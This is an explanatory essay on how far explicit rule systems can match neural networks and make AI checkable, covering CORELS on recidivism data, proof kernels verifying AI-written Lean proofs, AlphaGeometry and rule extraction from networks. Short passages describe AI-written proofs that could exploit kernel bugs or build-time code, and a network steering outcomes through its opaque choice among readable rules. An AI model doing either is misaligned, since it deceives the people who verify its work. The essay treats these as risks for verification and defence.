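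A limit on the text's length guarantees that rules can be analysed only if it is fixed in advance. Suppose each rule replaces two neighbouring symbols with two others, so that the text never gets longer. For any given starting text, a program can list everything the rules could produce. But *Mechanized Undecidability of Higher-order beta-Matching (Extended Version)* (2026) describes how no algorithm can decide, in general, whether such rules can turn a row of zeros of some length into a row of ones. Some cases are easy. The rules "00 → 10" and "01 → 11" can never do it, because neither can change the last zero in the row. For other rules, a program could check rows of ten, a hundred and a thousand symbols without learning whether a longer row would work. Kfoury describes the same contrast for termination. An algorithm can decide whether the rules terminate on a given starting text, but no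 algorithm can decide, in general, whether they terminate on every starting text.

Even a fixed limit may leave too many states to check. A five-state Turing machine confined to 100 squares of tape has $5 \times 100 \times 2^{100}$ possible configurations, or about $6 \times 10^{32}$. At a billion steps per second, running through them all would take about 20 million billion years. A solver may find a short proof instead, as the search for loops often did, but such a proof may not exist.

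Designers can also rule out endless runs by restricting the language, as Cedar does by leaving out general loops. Where rules need to change stored data, limiting the data may be enough to make analysis possible. A benefits system that stores ten yes-or-no facts about a claimant and a whole-number payment from 0 to 1,000 has 1,025,024 possible states. A computer can check all of them, even if there are ten thousand rules. If the rules can also add entries to the claimant's file without limit, and test the entries already there, no method can analyse every possible set of rules, even if each set contains only a few.

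## Do small rule-based models predict less accurately?

A system with fewer rules is easier to check, but it may miss patterns that a larger model would use. The loss in accuracy depends mainly on the data. When each input has a clear meaning, such as a person's age or number of previous offences, a short list of rules is often about as accurate as a much larger model, or a few percentage points less accurate. Small sets of rules are far less accurate than larger models when the inputs are pixels, sound waves or ordinary text.

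### A pattern that needs half a million rules

Some patterns are easy to describe but take an enormous number of if-then rules. The standard example is parity, which asks whether the number of true inputs is odd. For three inputs A, B and C, a decision set needs four rules and a default:

- Yes if A, not B and not C.
- Yes if B, not A and not C.
- Yes if C, not A and not B.
- Yes if A, B and C.
- By default, no.

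None of these rules can be shorter. A rule that left out an input would still apply after that input changed, even though the change would make an odd count even. Each rule therefore covers one combination of inputs. Half of the $2^n$ combinations of $n$ inputs are odd, so parity needs $2^{n-1}$ rules. For 20 inputs, that is 524,288 rules with 20 conditions each. No yes-or-no function of $n$ inputs needs more. *A Duality Between Depth-Three Formulas and Approximation by Depth-Two* (2017) gives the equivalent result for formulas that swap the roles of "and" and "or".

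A short program can compute the same function. It starts with "even" and switches between "even" and "odd" each time it reads a true input, so 20 inputs take 20 steps. The program is short because it keeps an intermediate result, which rules can also do. In *An Empirical Investigation into Deep and Shallow Rule Learning*, Beck and Fürnkranz (2021) define the parity of the last two inputs, use it to define the parity of the last three, and so on. This takes $2(n-1)$ rules, or 38 for 20 inputs. The intermediate concepts make the rule set shorter, but rules without them can express the same functions.

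However, Fürnkranz and colleagues point out that intermediate concepts make rules easier to understand only if they mean something to the user, and "parity of the last four inputs" means little to most people. Such concepts are also hard to learn from data. In *Learning Structured Declarative Rule Sets* (2020), Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues wrote that no existing system could learn deeply structured rules for realistic problems.

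Without intermediate concepts, a few rules cannot even approximate parity. A rule that leaves out an input applies to equally many even and odd combinations, and so does the overlap between two such rules, unless together they test every input. A set of three rules for 20 inputs is therefore right almost exactly half the time. *Approximating Boolean Functions with Disjunctive Normal Form* (2020) cites a 1997 theorem that a decision set for $n$ inputs needs at least $2^{n/16}$ rules even if it may be wrong in 1 per cent of cases, which is more than a million rules for 320 inputs.

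### What decision lists add

Real data rarely follow parity over 20 features, and some forms of rule can express more than others without longer rules. Rivest (1987), in *Learning Decision Lists*, proved that decision lists with at most $k$ conditions per line can express everything that these other forms can:

- Decision sets with at most $k$ conditions per rule. Write the granting rules as lines in any order, then add "otherwise refuse".
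- Decision trees that ask at most $k$ questions. Write each granting branch as a line.
- Sets of requirements with at most $k$ alternatives each, such as "student or employed". Refuse anyone who lacks every alternative in some requirement, and grant the rest.

Decision lists can also express policies that none of these forms can. For example, the benefits policy for residents who are students or have a child needs one condition per line as a decision list, but two per rule as a decision set, because each granting rule has to repeat "resident".

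*Research Note on Decision Lists* (Kohavi and Benson, 1993) corrected a mistake in Rivest's proof and showed that the difference can be much larger. Some lists with two conditions per line are equivalent only to decision sets in which at least one rule tests every input. Lists don't help with parity, though, because a first line that tests fewer than all the inputs applies to both odd and even combinations and misclassifies half of them.

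Rivest also gave an efficient algorithm that finds a list consistent with every example, if one exists for the chosen $k$. But the list may be long, and real records often fit no list perfectly, because two people with the same features can have different outcomes. The practical question is how few mistakes a short list can make.

### Rudin's case against the trade-off

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that complex models such as neural networks and random forests often predict no more accurately than simpler ones on structured data, meaning tables in which each column is a meaningful feature. The simpler models include decision lists and logistic regression, which adds up weighted features to estimate a probability. Many researchers assume that a model has to be complex to be accurate, but Rudin calls it a myth that this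 is necessary for such data.

In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in which entrants were supposed to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. Models that people could interpret directly were just as accurate. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' accuracy differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset.

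Rudin also criticises the evidence for a trade-off. A well-known diagram from DARPA, the US defence research agency, that shows accuracy falling as models become easier to explain is not based on any data. Researchers also have an incentive to tune their own new method carefully and the older ones poorly, since journals and conferences often reject papers that report little improvement.

These arguments support interpretable models in general more than small rule sets. The FICO model that Rudin describes was additive (it summed separate contributions from different features), and logistic regression isn't a set of rules either.

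### How CORELS finds the best short list

Most older programs build rules greedily, adding whichever condition helps most at the moment. Rudin notes that they may end up with 200 conditions where five would be equally accurate. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, present a program called CORELS that instead finds a list with the best possible score on the training data. The score, which should be as low as possible, is

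$$R = \text{share of training cases misclassified} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}.$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets how much an extra rule must reduce the error rate to be worth adding. At $\lambda = 0.005$, the reduction must be more than half a percentage point.

Trying every list would take too long, because 122 possible sets of conditions give about 25 billion ordered lists of five rules. CORELS therefore builds lists one rule at a time and discards unpromising beginnings. The first rule that applies decides the prediction, so rules added later cannot undo mistakes made by earlier ones. This makes the mistakes so far, plus the penalty for the rules so far, a lower bound on the score of every list with the same beginning.

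Suppose the best list found so far has three rules and misclassifies 33 per cent of cases, for a score of $0.33 + 0.015 = 0.345$. If the first two rules of another list already misclassify 34 per cent, every list that begins with those two rules will score at least $0.34 + 0.01 = 0.35$, so CORELS can discard all of those lists without evaluating them.

Other bounds shorten the search further:

- A list with no rules and only a default is wrong at most half the time. At $\lambda = 0.005$, the best list therefore has no more than 100 rules.
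- Each rule must decide at least 0.5 per cent of the cases, or removing it would improve the score.
- If several beginnings contain the same conditions in different orders, CORELS needs to keep only the best order.
- If people with identical features had different outcomes, any list must misclassify some of them.

When CORELS has no partial lists left to extend, the best list it has found is provably optimal. Rudin reports that the search took less than a minute on the recidivism data described below. The proof covers only the training data and the conditions CORELS could choose from, so the list still has to be tested on new cases.

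### Three rules against COMPAS

COMPAS is a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. It requires answers to more than 130 questions. Angelino and colleagues compared it with CORELS on records of 6,907 people from Broward County, Florida, predicting who would be charged with a new crime within two years. They divided the records into ten parts and tested CORELS on each part after training it on the other nine. The typical list was:

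1. If aged 18 to 20 and male, predict a new charge.
2. Otherwise, if aged 21 or 22 with two or three previous offences, predict a new charge.
3. Otherwise, if more than three previous offences, predict a new charge.
4. Otherwise, predict no new charge.

CORELS's lists were right 66.5 per cent of the time on average across the ten tests (standard deviation 1.8 points). COMPAS was right 66.0 per cent of the time (standard deviation 1.9 points) when medium and high scores were counted as predictions of a new charge. Always predicting "no new charge" would have been right about 54 per cent of the time, so both were useful but far from reliable. Random forests, logistic regression and several other methods did not differ significantly from CORELS in accuracy.

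The result is good evidence that a court gains little accuracy from the 130 questions, at least for this yes-or-no prediction. It is weaker evidence about complex models in general, because CORELS learned from Broward County's own records, whereas experts had designed COMPAS beforehand. The random forests also learned from the county's records, but from only 13 yes-or-no features, such as age groups, so they could not have found a pattern that depended on exact age or anything else outside those features.

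### Why a simple model may be among the best

Rudin explains such ties by the Rashomon set, all the models that are nearly as accurate as the best one on a given dataset. A limited amount of data is often not enough to identify a single best model. Each test in Florida used about 692 people, so chance alone would typically shift a model's measured accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points, too much for one test to reliably distinguish a model that is right 66 per cent of the time from one that is right 67 per cent. If a great many different models are this close to the best, at least one is likely to be simple.

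Under this argument, an accurate simple model is more likely to exist, but it is not guaranteed. For example, if outcomes followed the parity of 20 features exactly, no set of three rules would come close to the best model's accuracy. A tie between simple and complex models is also less surprising when even the best methods are wrong a third of the time, as in Florida, than when some model is almost always right.

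Equally accurate models can disagree about individuals. In seven of the ten tests, CORELS's lists resembled the one above. In the other three, they had an extra rule that predicted a new charge for people aged 23 to 25 with two or three previous offences. A 24-year-old with two previous offences would get opposite predictions from the two versions. Rudin sees this variety as an advantage because experts can choose the model that makes most sense to them, but their choice would also determine the 24-year-old's prediction.

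### How large is the loss on tables?

In other comparisons, small models were less accurate. In *Learning Optimal Fair Decision Trees*, Jo, Aghaei and colleagues (2023) searched for the most accurate trees of limited depth that treated groups such as races similarly. At the same level of fairness, the best complex models were on average 4.2 percentage points more accurate than these trees on new cases.

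More recent work suggests that part of the loss in accuracy comes from how programs learn rules. *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (2025) describes a method that trains a large group of boosted trees and then extracts 5 to 30 rules from it. On four datasets, these rules consistently predicted better than equally small tree-based models learned directly from the data.

In three examples from Tampere University, a classifier with only three rules competes with random forests and XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees. F1 is a score out of 100 that is high only if a model finds most of the cases it should and raises few false alarms.

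| Task | Measure | Three rules | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant breast tumours | Accuracy | 96.4% | 97% | 97% |
| Bad credit risks | F1 | 60.7 | 59.4 | 58.9 |
| Employees likely to leave | F1 | 46.7 | 23.7 | 45.1 |

The rules for employees are easy to remember. They flag anyone who meets at least two of three conditions: working overtime, having no stock options and being in an entry-level job. But the examples come from a web page meant to recruit companies to try the method, so they may be unusually favourable. The random forest may score low for employees because only one in six left, and a model that flags people only when their predicted chance of leaving is above 50% will miss most of those who leave. Lowering that threshold might close much of the gap. For tumours, the 0.6-point difference means 3.6 errors per hundred patients instead of 3.0, or a fifth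 more.

A rule set's accuracy can also depend heavily on its default, the prediction it makes when no rule applies. In *Learning High Coverage Discriminative Parsimonious Rulesets*, Antony, Sankaran and colleagues (2026) tested existing rule-learning programs on twelve datasets. On average, the rules from IDS applied to only 35 per cent of test cases, and those from RIPPER to only 31 per cent. The default decided the rest, with no conditions to explain the prediction. A third program, DefragTrees, covered far more cases, but on seven datasets it produced rules with eight or more conditions. Its accuracy also differed from that of random forests by more than 10 per cent.

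Other interpretable models can also be more accurate than rules. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compares sixteen interpretable methods on 216 tabular datasets. For predicting numbers, the most accurate methods were explainable boosting machines, which add up a separate curve for each feature, and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula. Methods that explicitly aimed for small models took significantly longer to train.

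The most accurate models for tables are now much larger. Tabular foundation models lead the October 2026 leaderboards reproduced in *TabAbax* (2026). These are neural networks trained on many tables that can make predictions about a new one without further training. The leaderboards don't show how far behind a small rule set would be. *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (2026) lists methods for one of the benchmarks, TabArena, including boosted trees, neural networks and logistic regression, but no small rule set. TabArena also ranks models by Elo, a rating based on how often one model beats another, so a model can get a high rating by consistently winning by a tenth of a percentage point.

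Large models can also help build small ones. In *Tabular Foundation Models Can Learn Association Rules* (2026), foundation models generated candidate rules, and CORELS and a similar program selected from them. On small tables, the resulting classifiers had few rules and were more accurate than those built from candidates generated by standard rule-mining programs.

### Images, language and raw signals

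According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), even large groups of decision trees cannot outperform neural networks on very large datasets with poorly defined features, because each test in a tree uses only one feature. In image recognition, for example, that feature may be a single pixel, which means almost nothing by itself. A rule such as "if pixel 300 is dark, it is a cat" fails when the cat moves slightly to the left. Recognising a cat takes features such as ears and whiskers, which neural networks learn from the pixels.

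Text is also hard to classify with a few rules. A rule that treats "bad" as a sign of a negative review will misread "not bad at all". An exception for "not bad" fixes this, but "not just bad but terrible" then needs another, and the exceptions soon outnumber the rules. The competitive systems for language, images and speech are all large neural networks.

Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, but argues that networks can be made more interpretable without losing accuracy. One network identifies birds by comparing parts of a photo with typical examples, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. It is about as accurate as the ordinary network it was built from. A person can see which comparisons led to the answer, but the network still has to compute how alike two heads look, and no small set of rules can replace that step.

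### What a test score leaves out

Benchmarks usually draw their training and test cases from the same source, so a model can score well by relying on a pattern that does not hold elsewhere. Rudin describes a neural network for chest X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable", which appeared on some images and indicated the type of machine. Its accuracy could fall sharply in a hospital with different equipment. Rudin claims that nobody would have missed this in an interpretable model. That is plausible for a rule that contains the word "portable", but a rule can also rely on a misleading feature that looks reasonable, such as "more than three previous offences", which partly reflects where the police make arrests.

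Both COMPAS and CORELS wrongly predicted new charges more often for Black defendants than for white ones. CORELS's lists use only age, sex and previous offences. Black defendants in the data tended to be younger and had an average of 4.4 previous offences, against 2.6 for white defendants, which may help explain the difference. Because people can read CORELS's rules, they can at least debate whether a court should use those features.

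Small models also need less information, so staff have fewer chances to make clerical errors. If staff enter 1 per cent of answers incorrectly, a form with 130 questions has a 73 per cent chance of containing at least one error, while a form with three has a 3 per cent chance. But a mistake in one of three answers is more likely to change the result, so the short form reduces wrong results by less than it reduces errors.

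In the New York grid project, inspecting the models revealed false assumptions and errors in the data. Correcting them improved predictions far more than changing the algorithm did, and the most accurate models in the end were small ones with meaningful features. Researchers could also train a large model on the corrected data, so they do not always need to use the small model for the final predictions to get this benefit.

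### When is the loss acceptable?

Small rule-based models are likely to lose little accuracy when a few meaningful features contain most of the available information and the outcome is hard to predict, as with reoffending. The loss is more often measurable when a table has many useful features or a good model can predict the outcome almost perfectly. Over a million decisions, a loss of 0.6 percentage points means 6,000 more mistakes, and a loss of 4.2 points means 42,000. A bank might accept such losses in return for rules it can check, but a hospital screening for cancer might not. For raw images, sound and text, the loss is too large to accept unless another system first turns them into meaningful features.

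An organisation can measure the loss of accuracy on its own data by training both kinds of model. Rudin proposes requiring anyone who introduces a black box for important decisions to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. A stricter version would ban the black box if an interpretable model performed equally well.

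## How do neural networks and small rule-based checkers work together?

A short list of rules cannot recognise a cat in a photograph or find a proof that mathematicians have sought for 150 years. AI systems built on neural networks have done both, but nobody can read their reasons from their weights. Engineers can have a network search for answers that a rule-based program checks, use it to translate ordinary text into rules, or turn part of the network itself into rules. Checking gives the strongest guarantee because it holds however the network found its answer, but none of these methods can prove that the rules match what people intended.

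### A small kernel and an untrusted author

A proof assistant is a program for writing proofs in a formal language and checking every step. Its kernel is the part that decides whether a proof is valid. According to slides from ITP School 2023, a proof assistant is much more reliable if its correctness depends on only a small amount of code.

Suppose a toy kernel has one inference rule: from "if P, then Q" and P, conclude Q. The assumptions are "student", "if student, then low income" and "if low income, then eligible". A proof of "eligible" takes two steps:

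1. "Student" and "if student, then low income" give "low income".
2. "Low income" and "if low income, then eligible" give "eligible".

At each step, the kernel checks only that the pieces match. If a proof goes straight from "student" to "eligible", the kernel rejects it, because no assumption has the form "if student, then eligible". The check is the same whether a person, a language model or a random symbol generator wrote the proof, so nobody has to trust the author.

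Lean is the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). Lean checks proofs by checking types. Each statement is a type, and a proof of it is an object of that type. A proof of "if P, then Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q, and the kernel checks that any input to the function is a proof of P.

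Kernels are small compared with the proofs they check. The 2016 kernel of the HOL Light proof assistant has about 396 lines of code, according to the notes in *HOL Light*. A participant in the Lean community's Zulip Chat Archive (2024) put Lean's kernel at a couple of thousand lines.

### A proof of 17 million lines

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The proof is a Lean library of about 17 million lines in 175,187 files (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). Reading it at one line every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would take about sixteen years.

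*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that the exported proof takes up 62 gigabytes. One independent checker, nanoda, accepted it after 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and another, con-leche, took 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64.

Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines that proves exactly the same theorems. All six kernels that Rubinstein ran accepted it, so mathematicians can be confident that the Riemann hypothesis is true, although most of them cannot yet explain why. A person could read this version in a month at ten seconds a line, but that would not be enough to understand the argument. Rubinstein is drafting a guide for human readers with the help of three AI systems. The draft of 22 November has 265 pages and still relies on thirteen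 hypotheses that it does not prove outright.

A derivation can thus be hard to understand even when each step follows a simple rule. R1's record of a thousand rule firings was already too long for most people to read, and this proof is vastly longer. The proof also shows that the 744-state Turing machine that halts only if the Riemann hypothesis is false, which has fewer than 1,500 rules, runs forever.

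### What readers still have to trust

The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof on four grounds:

- The formal statement correctly expresses the Riemann hypothesis.
- The library compiles.
- The theorem it proves is exactly that statement.
- Several proof checkers accept the proof.

In ordinary notation, the formal statement is that for every complex number $s$,

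$$\zeta(s) = 0,\quad s \notin \{-2, -4, -6, \dots\},\quad s \neq 1 \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; \operatorname{Re}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

A number theorist can check this line quickly. Its definitions come from Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematical library, and experts have vetted them carefully.

Other statements are easier to get wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right: for all natural numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and $n$ with $n \geq 3$, $a^n + b^n \neq c^n$. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, so the statement is false. This mistake would soon be noticed, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If an author accidentally required $n$ to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no numbers would meet the condition, and the kernel would accept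 a trivial proof.

Some statements are also too long to check at a glance. The formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib lacks. For the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, the essential definitions take about 5,600 lines. In November, Xena reported meeting no one who claimed to have checked all of them carefully. The strongest evidence that the definitions are right is that an AI system proved the theorem, since a mistake in the list of groups would probably have made the theorem false.

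A Lean file can also mislead readers if its author writes "sorry" in place of a missing proof or adds the desired result as an axiom. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends listing the axioms that a theorem depends on, which exposes both. The Riemann proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. The reference also treats unreviewed AI-written proofs as possibly malicious, because code that runs while Lean builds a proof could change how Lean interprets the theorem. The tool Comparator builds the proof in isolation and compares the theorem with a trusted copy of the statement.

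### Checking the checkers

The kernel can be wrong too. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance, and Lean accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), written by Lean's creator, explains that the kernel failed to check the type of one part of a complicated definition. The proof used this gap to derive a contradiction, from which anything follows. A week-old version of Nanoda also accepted the false proof, because it had an unrelated bug that the same proof exploited.

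Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, wrote that no independent checker was known to have caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. De Moura reported two days later that an AI specialised in cybersecurity had found other mistakes in Lean's kernel and that nanoda caught all of them, which partly answers Paulson's point. Independent checkers therefore help, but less if they share code or ideas. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its developer had copied the design of that part.

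Paulson also objects to how much a kernel like Lean's contains. The bug was in the code for nested inductive types, which allow definitions such as "a tree is a label with a list of smaller trees". A kernel that handles such definitions directly is more convenient, but it needs more code that everyone has to trust.

Developers have since begun to prove the checkers correct. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a checker written in Lean with a proof that everything it accepts has a model in set theory. If that set theory is consistent, con-leche's algorithm cannot accept a contradiction. Claude wrote both the checker and the proof, closely supervised by Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer. The official kernel checked the proof, so users don't have to trust Claude either, though they do have to trust that the official kernel checked that one proof correctly.

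A compiler bug could still make con-leche behave differently from its source code. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, and to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. The two compilers are very unlikely to have the same bug. *Candle* (2025) goes further with a version of HOL Light verified down to the machine code. Some assumption always remains, because of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

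A verified checker may also be unable to process a proof. The con-leche version supplied with Lean at the time declined the Riemann proof, without rejecting it as invalid, because the proof used a type that version did not support. Sutherland had to use a newer version.

So far, the danger from AI authors who cheat seems mostly theoretical. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports not having seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless asked to.

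The theorem stated in the Riemann proof follows from Lean's axioms as long as at least one of the checkers that accepted the full proof worked correctly. It is still unclear how Claude found the argument, but this guarantee does not depend on that.

### A deduction engine for geometry

Lean's kernel only checks finished proofs, but in AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind introduced in January 2024, the rule-based part also does much of the reasoning. This part is a forward-chaining deduction engine that combines a few dozen Horn rules about figures with a method for solving equations between angles, lengths and ratios. One rule is that if two lines are both parallel to a third, they are parallel to each other.

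The rules cannot create new points, so the engine always finishes, as Datalog does. For the same reason, it misses proofs that need an extra point. Suppose a triangle ABC has AB = AC, and the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. A language model might suggest adding D, the midpoint of BC. Triangles ABD and ACD then have three pairs of equal sides, so they are congruent and the two angles are equal. If a suggestion doesn't help, the model proposes another point and the engine runs again, which takes more time but cannot make the proof wrong.

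AlphaGeometry's rule-based engine alone solved 14 of 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, and the full system, which adds a neural network, solved 25. The successor system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved 42 of 50 olympiad problems in 2025. The network may contribute less than these results suggest, because later that year HAGeo solved 28 of the original 30 problems using hand-written heuristics instead of a network to choose which points to add to each diagram.

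Networks can also write olympiad proofs without the engine. In July 2025 a version of Google's Gemini reached the gold-medal standard at the olympiad with proofs in ordinary language, but human graders had to check them. AlphaGeometry's proofs consist of rule applications that a person can follow one by one. But a person can't see why the network added a particular extra point, and someone still has to translate each problem correctly into the engine's language.

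### When a network writes the rules

Language models now translate ordinary text into formal logic on a large scale. Hales reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took people about 20 work-years. The proof has about 500,000 lines. In 2026 Anthropic's AI produced 13 million lines for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. A kernel can check that such a translation is valid logic, but not that it preserves the meaning of the text.

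The theorem stated in a paper's Lean code can easily differ from the one the paper claims to prove. OpenAI released Lean code with 290 of its mathematical results in October 2026, and according to Xena, the code for about 38 of them does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that a paper came with Lean code might assume so.

Even when the theorem is right, the formal proof may follow a different argument from the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, report this mismatch in OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can blow up. The Lean theorem is still proved, but the check does not show that the English argument is valid. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving ambiguities in mathematical text is, in general, harder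 than the halting problem. This worst-case result rules out an algorithm that is guaranteed to translate every text faithfully, but a program may still translate most ordinary papers correctly.

Requirements for machines are often ambiguous as well. One autopilot requirement calls for a pull-up when the aircraft exceeds its sensor limits, without making clear when the pull-up must happen or how long it must last. Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Requirements Formalization*, designed a system called ARTEMIS to settle such questions by asking the user about examples:

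1. A language model splits the requirement into parts and translates each part into several candidates in a restricted form of English with a fixed meaning.
2. A program finds a short example of behaviour that about half of the candidates allow and the rest forbid.
3. The user accepts or rejects the example, and the program discards the candidates that disagree. It repeats this until one candidate is left for each part.

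Two of the candidates for the autopilot are "upon limit", which applies when the aircraft first exceeds its limits, and "whenever limit", which applies at every step when it exceeds them. Suppose the aircraft has to pull up one step later. If it exceeds its limits at steps 2 and 3 but pulls up only at step 3, it satisfies "upon limit" but violates "whenever limit", which also requires it to pull up at step 4. The user only has to decide whether this behaviour is acceptable, which is easier than judging a whole formula. Ten such answers can reduce 1,000 candidates to one, while an earlier system, LTLTalk, could need 999.

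Mendoza and colleagues tested the translations on 218 real requirements for ventilators, aircraft, robots and other systems. Each method produced ten candidates per requirement and succeeded if at least one matched a specification that experts considered plausible. ARTEMIS succeeded 1.57 times as often as the best rival method with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 1.43 times as often with GPT-4.1. For 101 requirements that one rival could not break into parts, ARTEMIS succeeded on 61 per cent with Gemini and 27 per cent with GPT.

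Newer models would probably do better, but the test also made success easier. The prompts listed the variables to use, so the models did not have to decide which measurements the text referred to. An attempt counted as a success if at least one of ten candidates was good, although a user would still have to find that candidate. For 31 of the 218 requirements, none of Gemini's 1,000 candidates was plausible.

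A separate test measured how many examples a user would have to judge. ARTEMIS never needed more than 11 for one requirement, compared with 93 for LTLTalk, and its examples were short, averaging about three variables and three steps. However, a program rather than a person judged the examples, by consulting an expert's specification, and the researchers made sure that every list contained a plausible candidate. A single wrong answer can eliminate the intended specification, and a real user who judged each example correctly 95 per cent of the time would get all 11 right only 57 per cent of the time.

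ARTEMIS guarantees only that the final specification agrees with the user's answers. If none of the candidate specifications was right, the final one can still be wrong about behaviour that the examples did not show. Nobody can see why the model chose one interpretation over another, but the finished rules are usually short enough for people to read and correct.

### Turning a trained network into a program

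Sometimes people want to know what rules an existing network follows. MIPS, a method that Eric Michaud, Isaac Liao and colleagues introduced in 2024, turns small recurrent networks into Python programs. A recurrent network reads its input one item at a time and stores information about earlier items as a list of numbers.

Suppose a network has learned to compute the parity of a series of zeros and ones. Its memory might always be close to one of two points, one for an even number of ones so far and one for an odd number. MIPS labels the points 0 and 1 and records how each input changes the memory.

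| Memory before | After reading 0 | After reading 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (even) | 0 | 1 |
| 1 (odd) | 1 | 0 |

It then searches for a short formula that fits the table, in this case "switch if the input is 1", and writes it as Python.

MIPS found correct programs for 32 of 62 algorithmic tasks, such as adding binary numbers. GPT-4 solved 30 of the tasks when asked to write the programs directly, but MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 did not.

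Once MIPS has extracted a program from a network, an engineer can verify that program like any other and run it in place of the network. Anyone who keeps using the network needs a further proof that the two agree on every input, because MIPS works from examples and small numerical errors in the network's memory might build up over a very long input.

MIPS works only if the task has a short program and the network's memory has a simple structure. The researchers looked for the smallest networks that could learn each task. Nobody knows a short program that recognises cats, so a faster computer would not be enough to extend MIPS to image recognition. Language models have become much better at writing code since 2024, so MIPS is now more useful for finding out what a network has learned than for producing programs. Some proposals for provably safe AI would require extracting programs from far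 larger networks.

### Networks that choose among rules

Engineers can also build rules into a network from the start. *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* (Debot, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) presents H-CMR, a model that reasons with concepts people understand. In a car, for example, a neural network might recognise "pedestrian present" in a camera image. One rule could then derive "danger in front" from "pedestrian present", and another could derive "press the brakes" from "danger in front".

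H-CMR learns several alternative rules for each derived concept and stores them in a memory. For each new image, a neural network gives every stored rule a weight, usually favouring one, and the model applies the rules to the concepts it has already predicted. The concepts have a fixed order, so no two can depend on each other. People can read all the rules in advance. If they correct a concept, the correction carries over to everything derived from it.

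Some properties can be proved from the stored rules, whatever the network chooses. If every rule for braking includes the condition "danger in front", the car will brake only if the model predicts danger. Proving that it always brakes when it predicts danger is harder, because every rule for braking would have to apply in that situation. Neither proof shows that the model recognises danger correctly, since that depends on concepts that a neural network extracts from the image.

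The choice of rule is opaque too, and it can determine the answer. If the memory contains the rules "brake if a pedestrian is present" and "brake if no pedestrian is present", exactly one applies to each image, so the network can control whether the car brakes by choosing between them. Each decision would come with a readable rule, but the reason for the decision would be hidden in the network's choice of that rule. Debot and colleagues prove that two rules per concept are enough for H-CMR to match the expressive power of an ordinary neural network. Their training method encourages rules that are typical of the data, which should make such pairs less likely but does not guarantee that they won't occur.

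Debot and colleagues report that H-CMR is as accurate as the best comparable models. The computation needed to train it grows with the number of rules per concept and the square of the number of concepts, so ten times as many concepts take a hundred times as much computation. Someone must also choose the concepts and label which ones are present in each training example.

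## Would a general AI system built from explicit rules be transparent?

In H-CMR, people can read the rules, but a neural network still recognises the pedestrian and chooses which rule to apply. Some researchers would like to build capable AI almost entirely from explicit rules, programs or probability models, which are known collectively as symbolic systems. They hope that people could then read what the system knows and why it acts as it does. This hope combines three separate claims:

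- Small systems are easier to understand than large ones.
- A symbolic system is easier to understand than a neural network of the same size.
- A symbolic system could be small and still handle a wide range of tasks.

The growth of XCON is good evidence that size affects how transparent a rule-based system is. The claim about systems of the same size is partly right, because explicit rules show how the parts of a system combine, though not always what those parts refer to. There is little evidence that a very capable symbolic system could be small. If such a system has to be large, a general AI made of rules would probably be too large for anyone to understand as a whole.

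### The argument from labels

John Wentworth's 2022 essay *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* denies that symbolic systems are clearer by nature. Its argument has three premises:

1. Interpreting a system means finding out what its internal parts correspond to in the world.
2. The labels in a symbolic model seem to provide the answer, but the system does not depend on them.
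3. Without labels, finding out what a symbol refers to is the same problem as finding out what a part of a neural network refers to.

The benefits rules look like this without their labels:

- If p17, then q4.
- If r2 and q4, then s9.
- If s9 and c5, then t3.

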